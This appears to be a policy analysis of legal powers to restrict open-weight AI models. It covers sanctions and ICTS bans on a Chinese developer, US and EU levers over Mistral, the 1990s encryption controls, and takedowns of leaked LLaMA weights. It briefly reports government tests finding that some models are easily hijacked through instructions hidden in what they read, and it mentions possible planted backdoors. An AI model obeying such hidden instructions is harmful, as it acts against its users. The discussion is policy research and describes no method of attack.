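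Hosts have their own speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Hugging Face could make the same argument about models it features or recommends. The argument is weaker for models it only stores, since anyone can upload one without an editor choosing it. An American who fine-tunes K3 and publishes the result would have a better claim, at least for the parts they created.

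The most promising challenge to a ban would therefore come from an American host, researcher or developer. A company that sells access to K3 could also sue, but a court would be more likely to see its business as a commercial service.

A law that named Moonshot would also face the objection that it punished a company without trial, which the Constitution forbids Congress to do. Kaspersky made this argument against a 2017 law that barred federal agencies from using its products, and TikTok made it against the 2024 act. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument both times because it regarded the laws as protective measures, not punishments.

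### A ban on Moonshot and a ban on Chinese models

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes two ways to use the ICTS rules against Chinese models. BIS could ban one developer's products, as it did with Kaspersky, or restrict a defined category of models, as it did with car technology. The effect would depend on who has the model and what they do with it.

| Who has the model | Ban on Moonshot's models | Ban on a category of Chinese models |
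|---|---|---|
| US host offering free downloads | Would have to remove K3 if the order covers free copies | Would have to remove every covered model, unless the rule exempts open ones |
| US cloud company selling access | Would have to stop selling K3 | Would have to stop for all banned uses |
| Start-up selling a fine-tuned K3 under a new name | Covered if the order includes software made "in part" by Moonshot | Depends on how the rule treats modified models |
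| US company with K3 already on its servers | Could probably keep using it internally | Could keep using it if the rule spares older models |

For a host, an ICTS ban could be stricter than sanctions. Under sanctions, Hugging Face might safely keep a copy of K3 that an unrelated American had uploaded. The ICTS rules depend on who made the software, and Moonshot made K3 regardless of who uploads it. But the Kaspersky order dealt mainly with sales and updates, and its clause on third parties covered resale, integration and licensing, so BIS would need to ban free hosting explicitly. The exemption for informational materials would be most likely to help the host against such a ban.

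BIS could restrict a US cloud company more easily. Selling access to K3 is close to reselling it, and a paid service has a weaker claim to the exemption than a free download. There are few large cloud companies, and they advertise the models they offer. A category rule could also be narrower. It could ban Chinese models in power grids and hospitals, for example, but leave them available to game developers. BIS could authorize a cloud company to host a model that passed security tests.

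Renamed models would cause the most trouble. The Kaspersky order covered white-labelled software because buyers might not know where it came from, and a start-up that sells K3 as its own after a little extra training is doing much the same thing. BIS would have to decide when a modified model stopped being Chinese. It could copy the repealed export rule on weights, which drew a similar line based on the amount of extra training. A model trained from scratch on K3's answers would be a harder case, because it would contain none of Moonshot's parameters. A start-up could also choose not to disclose where its model came from.

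If BIS treated a company that already had K3 on its servers like an existing Kaspersky customer, the company could probably keep using K3 but could not build it into a product for sale. BIS could try to ban internal use too, but it would have to find out what companies run on private machines. Allowing existing customers to continue made sense for Kaspersky because most would switch once updates stopped. K3 works without updates, so its users would have a reason to switch only when a better model became available.

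BIS would also have to show that a foreign national has an interest in the property. In the Kaspersky case, it relied partly on a Russian company's intellectual property in the software. Moonshot's copyright in K3 is less certain, so BIS might point to Moonshot's agreements with large hosts instead. That argument would work well against a cloud company that has signed such an agreement, but less well against someone giving away a copy.

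### Arguments for and against a ban

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that companies are adopting Chinese models without adequate checks. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu. Microsoft says it has not evaluated the models on its platform that it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, and leaves safety testing to the customer. Government tests have found that Chinese models are more easily hijacked through instructions hidden in the material they read, and that they increasingly repeat Chinese Communist Party positions in both English and Mandarin.

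Harrell bases the concern on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to support intelligence work, and on 2021 rules that require them to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours of finding them. A Chinese developer might therefore have to tell Beijing about a flaw before telling American customers. Under the reasoning in the Kaspersky decision, BIS would need to show only that Chinese law could compel Moonshot to help and that the company's product gave it a way to do harm. BIS would not need to prove that Moonshot had close ties to the security services.

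That second part is much easier to show for Moonshot's paid service than for downloaded weights. Users of the service send their data to Moonshot, which can change the model at any time. With a downloaded copy, the remaining danger is something Moonshot put into the model before release. This could be serious if the model runs as an agent with access to a company's systems, but testing might find it.

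Harrell adds that a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 does not appear to include any hack that Beijing clearly carried out through a major Chinese technology company. Not every detail of such attacks is public, and China may prefer to wait until its products are hard to remove. Still, the record gives some reason to ask for evidence about a particular model before banning it.

JP Schnapper-Casteras, general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues against a ban in an article published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The article cites a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Schnapper-Casteras argues that a ban would raise these start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept full access, and asks how it would treat a model running on local servers, one that an American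 start-up has improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe. Schnapper-Casteras would prefer to punish fraud and theft of trade secrets and leave publicly available weights alone.

The venture firm has money at stake, but it raises good questions about modified and local copies, and a Kaspersky-style order would handle those copies poorly. A narrow category rule based on published tests seems the most defensible use of these powers. It could keep a model with demonstrated weaknesses out of a hospital's systems without stopping a student from downloading it. A ban on free downloads would bring much greater legal risk, and users could easily get around it.

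### Outside the US market

An ICTS ban would govern the US market. It would not stop a company in Brazil from downloading K3 from Alibaba's ModelScope in China, or a French university from sharing a copy with a German one. Moonshot would not have to take down its files in China, and foreign businesses could keep building products with them.

American companies that serve foreign users are in a less certain position. The ICTS rules forbid a US person from facilitating a foreign person's transaction if the same transaction would be illegal for a US person. BIS might argue that Hugging Face breaks this rule when it sends a banned model to a user in Berlin. The company could reply that the rules aim to protect the US supply chain, and that BIS says importation does not include exports. But it might remove the file worldwide, as Google did with Kaspersky's apps, before the question is settled,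 and users in Berlin would then need to use another site.

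## Mistral and 1990s encryption: developers in allied countries

Mistral AI, a Paris company, publishes some of the most capable open weights made outside China and relies on American companies for chips, cloud services and hosting. US law lets the US government hurt Mistral in many of the same ways as Moonshot, but doing so would damage an alliance. European authorities, unlike American ones, could order Mistral not to publish. The US government sought similar help from its allies in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, and it gave up most of its own encryption controls in 2000.

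### Mistral's models and its American suppliers

Mistral previewed its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the model's improved coding and cyber defence scores to three weeks of extra training between the two dates. The model uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Mistral says it matches Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on an independent index of coding agents while using 47% fewer tokens. The company also claims a lead in defensive security, but its own chart shows two Chinese models scoring 56% and 57%, compared with 51% for Large 4.

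Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. The June letter that took two Anthropic models offline gave those businesses good reason to worry. Mistral also advertises that it trained Large 4 "from scratch on European infrastructure".

The chips are probably American, even if the data centres are European. Mistral trained the previous model in the series, Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Together, those chips have a TPP of about 47 million, four times what a Chinese company can now rent abroad before its supplier needs a licence. Mistral also chose Nvidia chips for the computing centre it is building south of Paris. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to Mistral's models, and its investors include Nvidia, Microsoft and the Californian venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.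 Its largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

Mistral depends least on its American host. It released its first model in 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link, which let users copy the file from one another's computers without a central website.

### Which US powers apply to an ally

| Lever | What Washington would need | Effect on weights already published |
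|---|---|---|
| Chip licensing | A new BIS rule, or an is-informed letter to Nvidia | None |
| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting a threat to US security or foreign policy | None directly |
| SDN List | A declared emergency and an order whose terms fit Mistral | US hosts would have to close Mistral's account |
| ICTS ban | A link to a foreign adversary | US hosts might have to remove the files |

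Chip export controls give the United States its strongest legal power over Mistral. Because of the foreign direct product rule, Nvidia servers are subject to the Export Administration Regulations even in France. If the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence for French buyers, Mistral could keep using the servers it has but would struggle to train a much larger model.

An ICTS ban is the least plausible, because naming France a foreign adversary would be an extraordinary step against a NATO member.

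*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares access to AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades. After the letter to Anthropic, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Sanctions on Mistral would strengthen the case for replacing American suppliers altogether.

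Any loss of European customers would be gradual, however. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and fund four or five computing centres with about 100,000 processors each, but it would still import the processors. A US administration that cared mainly about the next two years could discount the risk.

Washington would find Dutch cooperation harder to discount, because US controls on China's chip industry depend partly on the Netherlands restricting ASML's sales to China. The Dutch government would have less reason to help if Washington took action against Mistral, whose largest shareholder is ASML. American businesses would object too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face joined Mistral in a July 2026 statement supporting open weights.

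### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The US government has already shown that it will sanction an institution in an allied country. The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions over its investigations of the United States and its allies, chiefly Israel. *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (Duval, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the government had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and four other officials.

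The State Department sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself on 9 October. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges were already suing to overturn the sanctions on them. The usual ban on providing US services to a sanctioned party applies, but the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) says the court has a six-month wind-down period and some services are exempt.

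Much of the pressure comes through ordinary suppliers. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) cites a court official's estimate that over 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on US companies in early 2025. The court has since reduced that reliance, but the institute thinks ending it completely is nearly impossible. It also expects European companies to cut ties with the court out of fear.

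Mistral would be exposed in the same way. If OFAC blocked it, Microsoft and Amazon would have to stop selling its models, Nvidia would have to stop supplying it, and many European banks would hesitate to keep its accounts. None of this would require an order to anyone in France. Unlike the court, though, Mistral has already released model weights that work without these services.

The sanctions on the court are stronger evidence that Washington could sanction a developer than that it is likely to. The administration was hostile enough to the court to accept a quarrel with Europe, but it has made no comparable accusation against Mistral.

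### The blocking statute

The EU has a law against this kind of pressure, called the blocking statute. *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains that the EU adopted it in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya that also restricted companies outside the United States. The statute forbids EU companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them claim damages for losses those laws cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would do serious harm.

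The annex to the EU blocking statute lists US measures on Cuba and Iran, but not the US order against the International Criminal Court (ICC) or the EAR. As Duval points out, the Commission could add the order without a vote of approval from the Council or the Parliament. It has hesitated. In November, EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December, Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath again gave no clear answer about using it, as Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reports. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urges the Commission to act before the US licence for dealings with the court expires.

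Adding a law to the annex of the EU's blocking statute may not change much. After the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in 2021. According to the law firm Willkie (2022), Telekom did not have to give reasons when it cancelled, but in court it had to show that it was not trying to comply with a listed US law. National judges must also consider whether reversing a cancellation would be proportionate, including the economic hardship to the company. A company with more to lose in the United States therefore has a stronger case for letting its cancellation stand.

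The penalties are also small compared with losing the American market. *US secondary sanctions*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, notes that only a few EU countries punish breaches at all. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000, while the Netherlands treats a breach as a crime. Even *Defending Justice* (2025), in which the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq argues for using the statute, concedes that member states have applied it rarely and in different ways.

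Duval argues that the court is a better case for the statute than Iran was, because caterers and electricity companies in The Hague have much less to lose in the United States than international banks do. Mistral's suppliers look more like the banks, since nearly all large cloud providers, chip distributors and payment companies have American business to protect.

The statute also binds only EU companies, so the Commission could not use it to make Nvidia ship a server or an American host keep a page online. But an American company's French subsidiary counts as an EU company. If the annex covered sanctions on Mistral, Hugging Face's French subsidiary could face contradictory orders from the EU and the US.

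### What European authorities could order

If the United States had good evidence that an unreleased Mistral model was dangerous, it could ask Europe to stop the release. EU export law covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and treats putting software online for people outside the EU as an export. Mistral would therefore have to meet any licence requirement before uploading its weights.

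No such requirement exists today. The current control list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), has no entry for model weights. It also exempts software and technology "in the public domain", a term it defines much as the US rules define "published". Copyright alone does not remove the exemption. The list defines software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. A file of weights does not fit that definition well, but the exemption also covers technology, so published weights would probably be exempt under either category.

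The European Commission normally updates the EU's export control list to reflect commitments that member states have made in international export control groups. A control on published weights would need a new entry and a change to the public-domain exemption. France could act sooner on its own, because EU law lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. It would need to show a security risk, so an American complaint about competition would not be enough.

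Authorities can also control unlisted items that may be going to a military user in an embargoed country. This power suits a sale to a suspicious buyer much better than an open upload, which has no particular recipient.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, governs the European market, not exports. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and restrict their sale or release in the EU. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

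The act exempts developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence from some of the technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because of its conditions for large hosts.

Even a fully open model loses this exemption if it poses a "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the repealed US rule on weights. The usual estimate of 6 × N × D gives the amount of training data at which Mistral Large 4 would reach that level, with N as the 49 billion parameters it uses for each token:

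D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

Leading developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and the extra training after the preview also counts toward the threshold. Large 4 is therefore probably near or above it. If it is above, Mistral must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's documents do not show whether the model complies. Its scientific panel can prompt an investigation with a formal warning. The Commission can require safeguards only after an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model when necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a safeguard.

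A US official would therefore need to present test results showing, for example, that the model could break into well-defended networks and that its safeguards would fail once the weights were public. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure is weak evidence of how modified copies would behave.

Timing matters more than the choice of law. The AI Act could keep a model off the European market, and export controls could stop Mistral from sending it elsewhere, but officials would have to apply either law before the model was uploaded. European officials could enforce these laws against a company in Paris, but they would be no more able than US officials to stop an upload in Beijing.

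### Encryption controls and the foreign products

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and let companies freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. In late 1996, it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys.

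Critics replied that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere, and researchers set out to count the alternatives. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated a survey that a US security company had run since 1993:

| Survey date | Foreign products | Countries making them |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 |

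At least 167 of the products in the later survey used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. They also describe Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Brokat later won half of the European market.

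Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research behind these numbers. The survey counted products, not customers, and some of the increase may reflect better searching, since the update focused on finding products that the earlier survey had missed or that had appeared since. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls might have discouraged US companies from improving the security of ordinary software. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in the programs most people used, even though a determined buyer could get it from abroad.

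### Wassenaar and the relaxation of 2000

The US government tried to close the gap by getting other countries to adopt similar limits. It worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 33 countries that coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on common lists but apply them through their own laws.

Wassenaar had nominally controlled all encryption, but it exempted mass-market software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the members removed controls on products with keys of up to 56 bits and limited the mass-market exemption to 64 bits. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, describes the change as closing a loophole.

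Washington had persuaded its allies to limit the encryption software that companies sold, but the agreement left another exemption in place for software that programmers gave away. The GNU Project, which develops free software, first feared that the new limits would cover its programs. When it read the final text, it found that software in the "public domain" still seemed to be exempt and concluded that this had been a false alarm. The EU's current list keeps the same distinction, denying encryption software the mass-market exemption but not the public-domain one.

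The US rules did not last much longer. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Congress was also considering bills to change the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee approved one, but it went no further.

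On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of the restrictions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to non-government users after a technical review, except to embargoed countries and sanctioned parties. Programmers could publish source code without a review if they emailed the agency the code's web address and charged no fee or royalty for products built with it. Under the rule, posting code where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a prohibited user.

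The Commerce Department had promised to respond if the EU let its companies trade encryption more freely. In October 2000, it dropped the 30-day wait for exports to EU members and eight other countries. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement later abandoned its 64-bit limit for mass-market products, and the United States followed with a rule published in the Federal Register (2002).

The Bureau of Export Administration did not accept that the controls had failed. It argued that they could still be very effective because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, though it admitted that open-source software was harder to control. In fiscal year 2000 it approved 842 licence applications, worth about $1.9 billion, and refused nine.

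### How well the comparison fits AI models

Woodward and Rogoyski think that encryption shows how badly export controls cope with software that people can copy at almost no cost, and that open weights raise the same problem. They are right about the finished weights file. A trillion-parameter model takes longer to copy than an encryption program, but each copy is as good as the original, and anyone who has one can make more without the developer's help.

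Producing model weights takes far more computing hardware than writing encryption software did. In the 1990s, a few skilled programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, so hundreds of foreign companies could enter the market. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, before electricity. They cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Washington can withhold chips from Mistral, but it had no equivalent input to withhold from foreign encryption developers. Withholding chips would probably delay Mistral's next model by much more than the 1990s controls delayed a Swiss encryption company.

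Chips also limit who can use a large model. Anyone with a home computer could run strong encryption in 1999, whereas most users of Large 4 will depend on a hosting company, which a government can regulate.

As with Chinese developers, the advantage from scarce chips shrinks over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about 2,000 in 27 months. Mistral could therefore match today's best models even if it never received another large shipment of chips.

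In 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration could be reassured that most new encryption producers were in countries that shared US security concerns. Several of the most capable open-weight models now come from China, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. An agreement between the US and France to hold back Mistral's next model would not apply to the Chinese developer Zhipu, and a European company that had planned to use Mistral's model could download Zhipu's instead.

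## LLaMA and later takedowns: removing weights that are already public

In March 2023 Meta tried and failed to get leaked copies of its language model LLaMA taken off the internet. Meta had a stronger legal position than anyone now has against Kimi K3, because it claimed to own the LLaMA files and had not agreed to their publication, whereas Moonshot published K3 on purpose. An order against hosting the K3 file would therefore probably achieve little. An order against running the model for customers would affect far more people, because hardly anyone has the hardware to run K3 themselves.

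### Who can make a US host remove weights

Copyright owners have the quickest way to get published weights taken down. Under section 512 of the copyright statute, a host does not owe damages for files that its users upload, provided it removes them promptly when the owner sends a notice. The notice must identify the work and the file, and the sender must swear to be the owner or the owner's agent. No judge reviews the notice, and a host may ignore it, but the host then risks damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. If the uploader objects in a counter-notice, the host normally restores the file after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues.

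Only Moonshot has an obvious claim to the copyright in K3, and its licence allows anyone to redistribute the files. The US government can't send a takedown notice on Moonshot's behalf. Anthropic can't send one either, even if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's terms assign any rights in those answers to the customer.

Authors may be an exception, because if K3 can reproduce a novel word for word, the novelist could argue that the weights contain a copy of it. In November 2025 a Munich court accepted that argument about song lyrics in OpenAI's models, while a London court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. A US takedown notice on this ground would also threaten most American open models.

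A court can order a host to remove a file only if someone has a legal claim. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld an injunction that stopped the magazine *2600* from posting or linking to DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs that a Norwegian teenager had helped to write. The judges accepted that code is speech but allowed the order because it targeted what the code did. The film studios had a claim because a 1998 statute bans tools that defeat copy protection, but no similar statute covers AI models.

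An injunction also binds only the parties and those acting with them, so DeCSS stayed available elsewhere. In a related 2004 case, a California appeals court found that the program had spread too widely to justify an injunction protecting it as a trade secret. An American lab that sued over trade secrets in K3 would probably face the same objection.

An agency can order the removal of public weights only if Congress has given it that power. Sanctions and the rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) come closest to providing it, though the exemption for informational materials may limit both. Congress requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but that law doesn't cover the models that generate them.

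### Persuasion and threats

Officials can also try to persuade US firms to stop using Chinese models. That was the strategy in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, which draws on Axios. Officials' ideas included pressure campaigns against companies that use the models and publicity about possible backdoors.

The Supreme Court explained the limit on such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The NRA alleged that Vullo had also offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped working with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade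 others to cut ties with it, but they may not threaten a private company with legal trouble to make it suppress someone else's speech. Courts look at the official's tone and power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

An advisory that sets out test results for K3 is persuasion, even if hosts then remove the model. A Commerce official would be doing much what the NRA alleged if they told Hugging Face that an unrelated export investigation would go better without K3 on the site. Many requests fall between these two. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. Apple removed it the same day, and the developer sued.

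Such suits are hard to win. A court would have to treat the distribution of weights as protected speech, and the plaintiff would have to be a host or an American user, since Moonshot, based in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that people who blamed officials for removals on social media lacked standing, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. Even after the NRA's victory, its damages claim failed because an appeals court ruled that Vullo had immunity.

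A company with little at stake can act on a complaint even without a threat. Around the start of November 2025, Google withdrew its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Google left the weights available for download.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download all four models, about 220 gigabytes in total.

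Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub. One notice, later in March, targeted a GitHub project that contained a script for downloading the weights but not the weights themselves, and GitHub removed the project. Meta could not get the torrent taken down this way because it had no central host to notify.

By then other people had made the model much more useful. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which could run the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. Stanford closed its public demo within about a week, citing costs and weak content filters, but the training data and code stayed online.

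Two senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how the leak happened. In July Meta published Llama 2, which most businesses could use for free, and so dropped the restriction that the leak had bypassed. Copies of the original model remained on Hugging Face. One account, huggyllama, still offered one years later, with a note asking people to use it only if Meta had approved them.

Meta slowed casual users for a few weeks, but its takedown notices had no visible effect on developers who wanted the model. The notices would have had no legal basis if Meta had released LLaMA under a permissive licence.

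### Later withdrawals

Mistral chose not to fight a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted a compressed version of an unreleased model on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and jokingly suggested that the uploader consider attribution. Only Mistral, a French company, could have sent the American host a notice or authorized someone else to send one.

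In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published two versions of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test them for toxic output. The team had used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files. Users put copies back on Hugging Face, and commercial services kept selling access to the larger model. Microsoft had planned to release a third version, with 70 billion parameters, in the following days but never did, so the withdrawal kept only that version from the public.

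In September 2025 Microsoft disabled the code for VibeVoice, its speech-generation model, and took down the larger version's weights because people had misused the model. The code and weights had a permissive licence, and users reposted them.

No one has a reliable count of the surviving copies of any of these models, since torrents and private copies leave little public record. A removal at Civitai, an American site for image models, is better documented. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. By July, users had reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. K3's files are much larger, but one volunteer with enough storage could repost them too.

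### Downloads, mirrors and users in 2026

Chinese models now lead most measures of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year. Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 942 million.

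The change is even clearer in derivatives, the adapted versions that other users publish. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4% as developers moved on from Mistral's early models. If Hugging Face removed every Qwen model, it would also have to decide what to do about thousands of derivatives by people with no connection to Alibaba.

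Other counts show a smaller Chinese lead because they cover more kinds of model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over a year. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% of downloads of popular new models, the United States 27.9%, Britain 2.7% and Germany 2.4%. It uses data from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study that removed duplicate downloads.

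According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Hugging Face data, 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million public repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. That is still about 44,000 repositories, but officials who wanted to stop most downloads of one Chinese model family could start with a few dozen of them.

ModelScope's share is harder to establish because Lambert and Brand count only Hugging Face. In mid-2025 Alibaba said that ModelScope had more than 70,000 models and 16 million users, which suggests a much smaller catalogue than Hugging Face's but a large audience. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from mainland China since 2023, but Chinese laboratories still publish on it, and developers in China get American models from ModelScope or an unofficial Hugging Face mirror. If the US blocked access to Chinese models, Americans could get them in the same ways.

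Neither site publishes a full breakdown of where its users live, but Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek is therefore popular in some of the countries where US orders have the least force.

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 22% used Qwen, 8.6% Meta's Llama and 0.8% Mistral. After adjusting for factors such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

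On OpenRouter, Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026. By July they handled more than four times as many tokens, according to *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026). OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

### What the House committees found in American companies

The joint House report of November 2026 gives the most detailed evidence about US businesses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs two customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the other summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

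DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that it had built into a larger system could take up to six months. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

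Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so an order barring payments to Moonshot or Alibaba would not have affected their use of the models.

Price explains much of American companies' use of Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut its AI spending almost in half by using GLM-5.2 and Kimi. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up Lindy has replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's. Quality matters too. The top American model in a ranking of open models that the committees consulted was tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

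The committees also cite the 41% figure as a sign of how widely Americans use Chinese models. It is weak evidence because it counts downloads worldwide. The company records are much better evidence, though three technology firms can't represent the whole economy.

### What download counts miss

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every hour adds thousands of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of customers may add one. Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges, for example, could all come from a single download. Cloud companies often keep their own copies, and the count excludes downloads from ModelScope and torrents.

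The totals therefore favour small models. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. American open models are more competitive than the totals suggest. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and age, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 did poorly.

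Counts of derivatives are also imperfect because they depend on uploaders naming the original model. Lambert and Brand argue that the trend is still real because downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter traffic all move in the same direction. Their argument is convincing for the overall Chinese lead, but an official could not use any of these measures to work out how many American companies use K3.

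### Why K3 is easy to copy and expensive to run

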